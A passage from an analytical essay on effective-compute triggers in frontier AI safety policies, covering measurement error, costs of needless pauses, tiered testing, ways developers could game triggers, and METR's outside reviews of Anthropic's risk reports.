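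Koessler and colleagues also warn that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They recommend using such estimates to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds for individual decisions. A company or regulator could treat the cost ratio the same way by choosing it once, converting it into a confidence level, and applying that level to every model. Recalculating m for each release would repeat the least reliable part of the analysis when the pressure to release is greatest.

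### Simulations of delayed detection

Even a full assessment may not detect a danger immediately. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this delay. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and give the tests a sensitivity at each level, r. If the true danger level is y and the threshold is y*, and r is constant between them, the chance that the tests have revealed the crossing is

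1 − e^(−r × (y − y*))

The chance of detecting that a system has crossed the danger threshold is zero at the threshold and rises as the system becomes more dangerous. In the first example, the threshold is 5 and danger rises by 1 in each time step. With sensitive tests, evaluators detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, they take 1.5 steps on average and have just under a 10% chance of never detecting it on this scale.

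The results get worse if the developer runs out of suitable tests soon after the threshold. When sensitivity is very low above 6, evaluators with good tests still miss the crossing only about 10% of the time, because they usually detect it below 6. Those with weaker tests miss it 40% of the time. If the threshold lies beyond the well-tested range, both groups miss it more than 80% of the time.

These numbers illustrate the model and don't come from data on real AI systems. The model also assumes that tests never raise false alarms, that danger has only one dimension, and that later results never lower an earlier estimate. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that the sensitivity of real evaluations is hard to infer. The length of a time step is unspecified. If one step were the time needed for a fourfold increase at 9x a year, delays of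 0.5 and 1.5 steps would last about 4 and 11 months.

The simulations still help with the choice between frequent tests and better ones. If a model becomes dangerous at a random point between assessments, the average delay before the next assessment is half the interval. Moving from three months to six adds 1.5 months to that delay. In the first example, the better tests save one time step, so the change would be worthwhile if a step lasted longer than 1.5 months. By this reasoning, Anthropic's decision to test less often and more thoroughly is reasonable, provided that the tests did improve.

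Weak tests also reduce m. If a full assessment would detect only 60% of dangerous models, skipping it loses only 60% of the protection a perfect assessment would give. That is a reason to improve the tests before demanding a very low rate of missed triggers. Bova and colleagues conclude that the longer a developer puts off building good tests, the more it must later invest, and in less time, to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger.

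### Growth rates and the time between assessments

How often a rule requires an assessment depends on how quickly effective compute grows. The 9x and 81x rates are Anthropic's illustrations of normal and doubled progress, not forecasts. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the estimate reaches a trigger T after 12 × ln T / ln g months. The table assumes an s of 0.35 and continuous tracking. The figures in brackets show the share of each interval that a month-long assessment would take up.

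| Rule | Working trigger | Interval at 9x a year | Interval at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 4 | 7.6 months (13%) | 3.8 months (26%) |
| Fixed margin | 3 | 6.0 months (17%) | 3.0 months (33%) |
| 95% upper bound | 2.25 | 4.4 months (23%) | 2.2 months (45%) |
| 99% upper bound | 1.8 | 3.1 months (32%) | 1.6 months (64%) |

If effective compute grows 9x a year, the 95% bound requires an assessment about every four and a half months. This should be manageable, since it falls between the two fixed intervals Anthropic has used. At 81x a year, the same rule would require assessments more often than every three months, the interval Anthropic abandoned, and would keep the testing team busy almost half the time.

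Growth during the tests also matters more. Effective compute grows 1.2x in a month at 9x a year, and 1.44x at 81x a year. If a developer starts month-long tests at exactly 4x and continues training, its newest model will have reached about 4.8x or 5.8x by the time the results arrive.

These rates may be too low for a measure that includes improvements after pretraining. In version 2.2, Anthropic informally estimated that such improvements added a further 3x a year to its figures for compute and algorithms, for a total of about 35x. At that rate, a developer reaches a trigger of 4 in 4.7 months and one of 2.25 in 2.7 months. The policy described 1,000-fold growth in a year as a dramatic acceleration. At that pace, a developer would need an assessment every 2.4 months even with the higher trigger.

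A company that expects such growth can keep a strict standard practical by making each assessment faster or by measuring the multiple more precisely. Measurement that brought s down to 0.15 would raise the working trigger for a 95% bound to 3.1.

### When the multiple decides a pause

The same measurement error has far more serious consequences when the result can stop a training run. Under version 2.2, this could happen if a model had at least as much effective compute as another model that still lacked the security it required. Training would pause until Anthropic had put its Level 3 security in place and established that it was sufficient for the new model. Missing safeguards against misuse would not stop training, because the pause was meant to protect the model's weights from theft.

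Suppose a model in training has a true multiple of 0.8 relative to the model that needs the stronger security. With an s of 0.35, its estimate has a 26% chance of being 1 or more, which would make the company pause needlessly. A model with a true multiple of 3.2 has the same chance of needlessly reaching a trigger of 4, because both are 20% below their limits. With the earlier figure of $2 million, the expected waste from the needless assessment is about $0.5 million. If a pause lasts two weeks and idle hardware and staff cost a hypothetical $10 million a day, the expected waste from the needless pause is about $37 million.

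OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows that even a short pause can be a serious step. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced this. OpenAI described the wider security work as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". That pause was not caused by an effective-compute trigger, but a needless pause under Anthropic's rule could have lasted much longer, because it would have continued until the security was ready or a better measurement showed that the model was below 1x.

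A missed pause is also worse than a missed assessment. A developer can test a model late, but it can't recover weights that someone has stolen and copied. Both c and m are therefore larger for a pause than for an assessment, and their ratio could be higher or lower. If c rose to $140 million while m stayed at $38 million (19 times $2 million), the cost-ratio rule would justify a pause only when p exceeded 79%. A missed pause would have to cost about $2.7 billion to justify pausing at 5%.

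The multiple is easier to measure near 1x. If the two models' losses are equal, the multiple is 1 whatever the values of α and A, so most of the error from the baseline curve disappears. Test noise and the choice of tests still add error. With s at 0.15, the chance of a needless pause for the model at 0.8 falls from 26% to 7%, and the expected waste falls to about $10 million. That is still nearly 20 times the waste from the needless assessment at the higher s.

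Pausing on the basis of an upper bound would be disruptive here. With an s of 0.35, the 95% upper bound reaches 1x when the estimate is only 0.56x. Effective compute grows roughly in proportion to the operations spent within a run, so a run that would reach 1x after 100 days would have to stop after about 56. It would be better to use the early warning to prepare the security measures and repeat the measurement, and to pause only when the evidence was stronger.

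Anthropic has dropped this commitment and now argues that the world could become less safe if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections. If that is right, a needless pause could harm the public as well as the company. But the argument applies equally to a justified pause, so it is an objection to pausing unilaterally rather than to imprecise measurement.

### A cheaper middle tier for doubtful cases

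When the effective-compute multiple leaves real doubt about whether a full assessment is needed, a developer can first run a smaller set of tests for dangerous capabilities. It can then proceed to the month-long full assessment only if the results are worrying.

Suppose these tests cost a tenth as much as a full assessment, flag 90% of the models that have reached the trigger, and wrongly flag 20% of the others. Let m be 19c, treat a needless assessment as a complete waste, and count the cost of all testing, so that a miss costs 20c before subtracting the assessment it saved. In the running example, where p is 15%, the expected costs are:

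- 3.1c if the developer skips all further testing
- 1.0c if it goes straight to a full assessment
- 0.72c if it runs the cheaper tests first.

The middle tier is the best choice because its tests are usually enough to reach a decision. If they raise no flag, the chance that the model has reached the trigger falls from 15% to about 2%, below the 5% cut-off. If they raise one, the chance rises to 45%.

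With these figures and an s of 0.35, the developer should do no further testing when its estimate is below about 1.9, use the middle tier between 1.9 and 3.2, and go straight to a full assessment above 3.2. If m is 99c, the middle range drops to about 1.5 to 2.4, so the model in the running example needs a full assessment immediately.

The savings depend on the cheaper tests catching models that the multiple has misjudged. In this example, the tests have to catch at least 80% of the models at or above the trigger to be worth using. If they caught only half, the expected cost of the middle tier would rise to 1.9c, almost twice that of going straight to the full assessment. The tests should measure dangerous skills directly and use fresh questions, because a model that did badly by chance on the benchmarks behind the multiple will look weak again if the developer reuses them.

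Several existing policies have tiers, though none uses these cut-offs. OpenAI uses automated tests as a middle tier before its deeper investigations. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones, starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend using raw training compute only as a first filter.

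The European code of practice uses lighter tests differently, as a supplement to full assessments. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes lighter evaluations at set trigger points during development, followed by a full assessment before the model goes on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, presents the lighter tests as part of continuous risk management. They can reveal a problem between full assessments, but a good result doesn't normally excuse the developer from the next full assessment. This arrangement costs more than using the middle tier to grant exemptions, but an unreliable lighter test does less damage because the full assessment before release can still catch what it missed.

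## How each rule can be gamed and what limits it

The error rates given so far assume that a developer is as likely to overestimate the multiple as to underestimate it. But a developer can make choices that lower the estimate to avoid an assessment, and it has a motive to do so because it pays for a needless assessment while the public bears most of the harm from a missed one. No public evidence shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind did this with their triggers, and the gaming methods described here are inferences from how each rule works.

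### What a developer could adjust

If only the best estimate counts, the developer needs a single defensible number below 4. It can calculate the multiple in several ways and report the lowest result. Suppose the true multiple is 5 and the choice of tests and baseline gives each calculation an independent log error of 0.25. A calculation fixed in advance has a 19% chance of coming out below 4. If the developer tries five, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The developer can also choose which curve to fit. In the earlier example from Karypis and colleagues, lowering the floor from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced a multiple from 4.4 to 3.7, although both curves fitted the data almost equally well.

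The developer can also choose which checkpoint to measure (a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during or after training). Loss often drops near the end of a run, when developers reduce the size of the training steps. With an exponent of 0.15 and a remaining loss of 0.26, measuring a checkpoint whose loss is 0.01 higher makes a true multiple of 4.5 look like 3.5.

Under the upper-bound rule, the developer can shrink the error bars instead of the estimate. With an estimate of 2.8 and an s of 0.35, any confidence level below about 85% puts the bound under 4. Combining two smaller changes also works. If the developer leaves out enough sources of error to report an s of 0.25 and uses a 90% level instead of 95%, the bound is 3.9. A policy that specifies only "90%" is also ambiguous, because the top of a two-sided 90% interval is a 95% one-sided bound. An estimate of 2.4 could therefore require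 an assessment under the two-sided reading but not under the one-sided reading.

With a fixed margin, the developer has less room to adjust the error bars but knows exactly where to stop. If the trigger is 3, it can end a training run when the estimate reaches 2.9. This is a minor abuse because the margin still limits the risk. At an s of 0.35, the model has an 18% chance of having really reached 4x, compared with 47% for a model stopped at 3.9 under the best-estimate rule. The bigger problem is that, if the multiple comes from pretraining loss, the developer can stop pretraining at 2.9 and spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning, which barely changed the loss of OpenAI's o3 but greatly raised its scores.

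To get around the placement default, a developer has to claim that its model fits a curve when it doesn't. In the earlier example, the multiples were 2 for biology, 3.5 for general science and 9 for long coding tasks, so the model failed the proposed limit on disagreement between tests. If the developer drops the coding tasks, the ratio of the highest multiple to the lowest is 1.75, which passes, and the average is 2.6. Less obviously, the developer can combine biology and coding into one "technical" score. That score is 4.2, close to the 3.5 for science, and the average of the two is 3.9, so the model passes both checks without the developer leaving out any data.

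Under a judgement rule, the developer can adjust the meaning of "significant" or the comparison behind it. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration partly as double the fastest rate of progress it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to its research. Someone has to decide which generations count. The definition also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company could accept that progress had doubled but attribute it to hiring or more computing power.

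### Honest choices that lean one way

Careful researchers make many of the same adjustments for good reasons. They replace tests whose answers have leaked into training data, discard failed baseline runs and correct bad fits. An adjustment becomes gaming when they choose it because of the result it gives. An honest team can also bias its result by checking unwelcome numbers more thoroughly than welcome ones.

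Staff can bias the result without being dishonest if they remeasure a model only when the first estimate is 4 or more, in case something went wrong, and accept the second result if it is lower than 4. With an s of 0.35 and independent errors, this raises the chance of missing a model with a true multiple of 5 from 26% to 46%. Averaging the two measurements, or remeasuring models on both sides of the line, would avoid the bias.

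Unequal effort in drawing out the models' abilities can have a similar effect. Staff tested the reference model thoroughly during its full assessment, while the new model has had only a quick automated check. If the developer compares the reference model's best scores with the new model's first attempt, the multiple will be too low. On the hypothetical benchmark where a fourfold increase in compute adds 10 points, underestimating the new model's score by 5 points halves the multiple, so a true multiple of 5 would be estimated as 2.5.

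Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is improving its safety tests or evading its own rules. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder autonomy tests listed in its first policy with tests it believed were stronger, although on one reading it had to change the policy first. A critic separately accused the company of treating a danger threshold as only a warning line, then withdrew the charge after other readers found the wording ambiguous. This ambiguity had left Anthropic open to an accusation it couldn't easily disprove.

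### The overtraining detour

In 2024, one response to the Claude 3.5 Sonnet decision gave a worked example of how a developer could raise effective compute ninefold in two steps, each below 4x. The example relies on overtraining, or training a small model on far more data than is compute-efficient. Developers often do this because small models are cheaper to run.

The example starts with a model of N parameters trained on 20N tokens, which is about the most efficient ratio, and counts compute as 6 × parameters × tokens.

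| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | N | 20N | 120N² | |
| Overtrained model | N/3 | 180N | 360N² | 3x |
| Large efficient model | 3N | 60N | 1,080N² | 3x |

The overtrained model uses three times the compute of the reference model but performs about the same. The large model uses three times the compute of the overtrained one. Neither step reaches 4x, but the large model uses nine times the compute of the reference model and uses it efficiently, so it is much more capable.

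An early reply was that the example counts compute, not effective compute. If effective compute is based on performance, the first two models have equal effective compute and the whole ninefold increase comes in the second step. The corrected Chinchilla law supports this. If the reference model has 70 billion parameters, the law predicts a remaining loss of 0.157 for that model, 0.153 for the overtrained model and 0.106 for the large model. The overtrained model therefore has about 1.1 times the reference model's effective compute, and the large model has about 7.9 times the overtrained model's, well above the trigger.

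The critic accepted that this was a reasonable definition but questioned whether Anthropic was using it. Researchers also calculate effective compute by measuring how much compute a new architecture saves in efficiently balanced runs and multiplying a model's actual compute by that factor. The detour still works under that method, because it counts all of an overtrained model's compute, including the part that hardly improved the model. Anthropic had not published its method, but its later definition, based on performance in relevant tests, prevents the detour.

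The reference model provides a second defence, because Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had fully assessed. If the overtrained model was not fully assessed, the large model would be compared with the original reference model, and its multiple would be 9 even on a plain count of operations.

That defence also has a gap. If the developer volunteers the overtrained model for a full assessment, it becomes the new reference model, and the large model is again only 3x ahead when measured by compute. The developer can therefore avoid an assessment of a strong model by undergoing an easy one of a weak model. A measure based on performance would still put the large model 7.9x ahead, enough to trigger an assessment, so a policy needs both protections.

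### Bunching below other regulated thresholds

Economists look for this kind of behaviour by counting the people or firms that report figures just on the favourable side of a threshold. They fit a smooth curve to the distribution away from the threshold, use it to predict how many cases should fall close by, and measure the excess, which is called bunching.

The nearest parallel to an assessment trigger is a threshold for closer scrutiny. Spain's tax authority has a special unit that monitors firms reporting more than €6 million in annual revenue. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that firms bunched just below that figure to avoid stricter enforcement. In France, many labour rules take effect at 50 employees, and *Why France Has So Many 49-Employee Companies* (Bloomberg Businessweek, 2012) reported that the country had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees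 as with 50. A count like this can't show how many of those firms stopped hiring and how many only adjusted their paperwork.

Fuel-economy ratings are also closer to effective compute because manufacturers do much of the testing themselves. The US gas-guzzler tax is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 for one rated at 22.4, and it rises in further steps at lower ratings. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that ratings clustered just on the favourable side of such steps, which suggests that carmakers fine-tuned their cars to qualify.

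New York's school-leaving exams are more relevant to honest bias. Schools marked their own students' papers and often re-marked those that had narrowly failed. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) estimated in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the pass marks. Pressure on schools to perform did not seem to explain this, and the teachers may have wanted to help students who had come close. The manipulation disappeared after the state stopped the re-marking and moved marking away from the students' own schools, and neither change required proof of anyone's motives.

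These studies used data on thousands of firms, cars or students. An AI company might make ten such decisions in a few years. If its estimates were spread evenly between 2 and 8 on a logarithmic scale, about one in ten would fall between 3.5 and 4. The chance of four or more in ten falling there is about 1%, so finding four would be suspicious. Milder bunching would be impossible to detect. Even this test requires the multiples, which Anthropic did not publish for the models it exempted.

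### Fixed methods, a fixed reference and published data

The most direct safeguard is to settle the method before anyone knows the result. Before a training run ends, the developer would record its tests and their weights, the baseline runs, the form of the curve, the checkpoint to be measured, the effort allowed for elicitation, and the sources of error and confidence level used to calculate any upper bound. It would give a dated copy to an outside body. In the earlier example, settling the method in advance would reduce the developer's chance of finding a result below 4 from 64% to 19%.

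A frozen method will become outdated, especially when training methods change quickly. The developer should be able to replace it, but for the first model affected it could calculate the multiple with both methods and act on the higher figure. If a new set of tests lowered a multiple from 4.3 to 3.7, the developer would still run the assessment. An honest developer would run at most one extra assessment for each change of method, and a dishonest one couldn't avoid an assessment by switching methods just before it was due. A developer could still switch early, while both figures were low, so it should also publish its reasons for the change.

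The policy also has to define which tests are thorough enough to make the tested model the new reference. Otherwise a developer could reset the comparison by running a few voluntary tests and calling them a full assessment. Outsiders could not tell which model Anthropic used as the reference for its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they could not have detected a reset.

If developers published the baseline data and each model's results, other researchers could fit different curves and check whether the decision depended on the developer's choice of curve. Companies may refuse because the data could help competitors. OpenAI's release of its pretraining losses in November 2026 suggests companies can publish more than they usually do. Publishing only the multiple and its interval would disclose much less and would still be enough to show that a decision was close.

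Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also let staff anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible breaches. This is useful if a team hides something from the officer, but less so if the officer made the questionable decision.

### What outside review found at Anthropic

In 2024, an Anthropic employee doubted that any outside organisation could yet carry out a proper audit. A METR researcher replied that access to the companies was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity. Access has since improved. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR still warned that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

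Later reviews varied in depth. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing.

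The most thorough check was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It saw training metrics and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. A reviewer with such data could recalculate an effective-compute multiple instead of relying on the company's figure.

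Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's capability index, the rate was 1.9 times as high, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny adds that including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. A company that wanted to report much less than a doubling could therefore have chosen from several defensible methods.

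METR also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work substantially, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

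This case shows the weakness of the best-estimate rule. If the 1.97 was about as precise as METR's later estimate, which has an s of about 0.16, there was roughly a 46% chance that the true figure was 2 or more. Anthropic's belief that its own estimate was too high would lower that chance, but not enough to justify an unqualified "not yet". The public wording may have been an honest summary of the central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty most relevant to the threshold.

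In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but disagreed about the threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had met its definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and days later it announced that it had.

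The review also had limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers had to trust its judgement about the rest. Sam McCandlish, once again Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information, and METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. A reviewer in that position can catch a misleading summary of the data more easily than scores that the company has selected or measured badly.

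*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows why access to unreleased models mattered. The public models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate, but the unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions and suggests that Congress demand the full version.

METR also published its review late, 113 days after the date of the models in the August report. At 81x a year, the rate Anthropic uses to illustrate doubled progress, effective compute grows 3.9-fold in that time, almost a full 4x interval. A reviewer checking a trigger would have to work much faster, and could if the company had registered its method in advance and the reviewer only had to repeat the calculation. The reviewer could then publish the multiple, its uncertainty interval and any departure from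 the registered method without revealing how the company trained the model.

Someone also has to order the review. According to the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to order one for the August report. METR's assessment went ahead because Anthropic agreed to it, and a developer trying to avoid assessments would be the least likely to agree.
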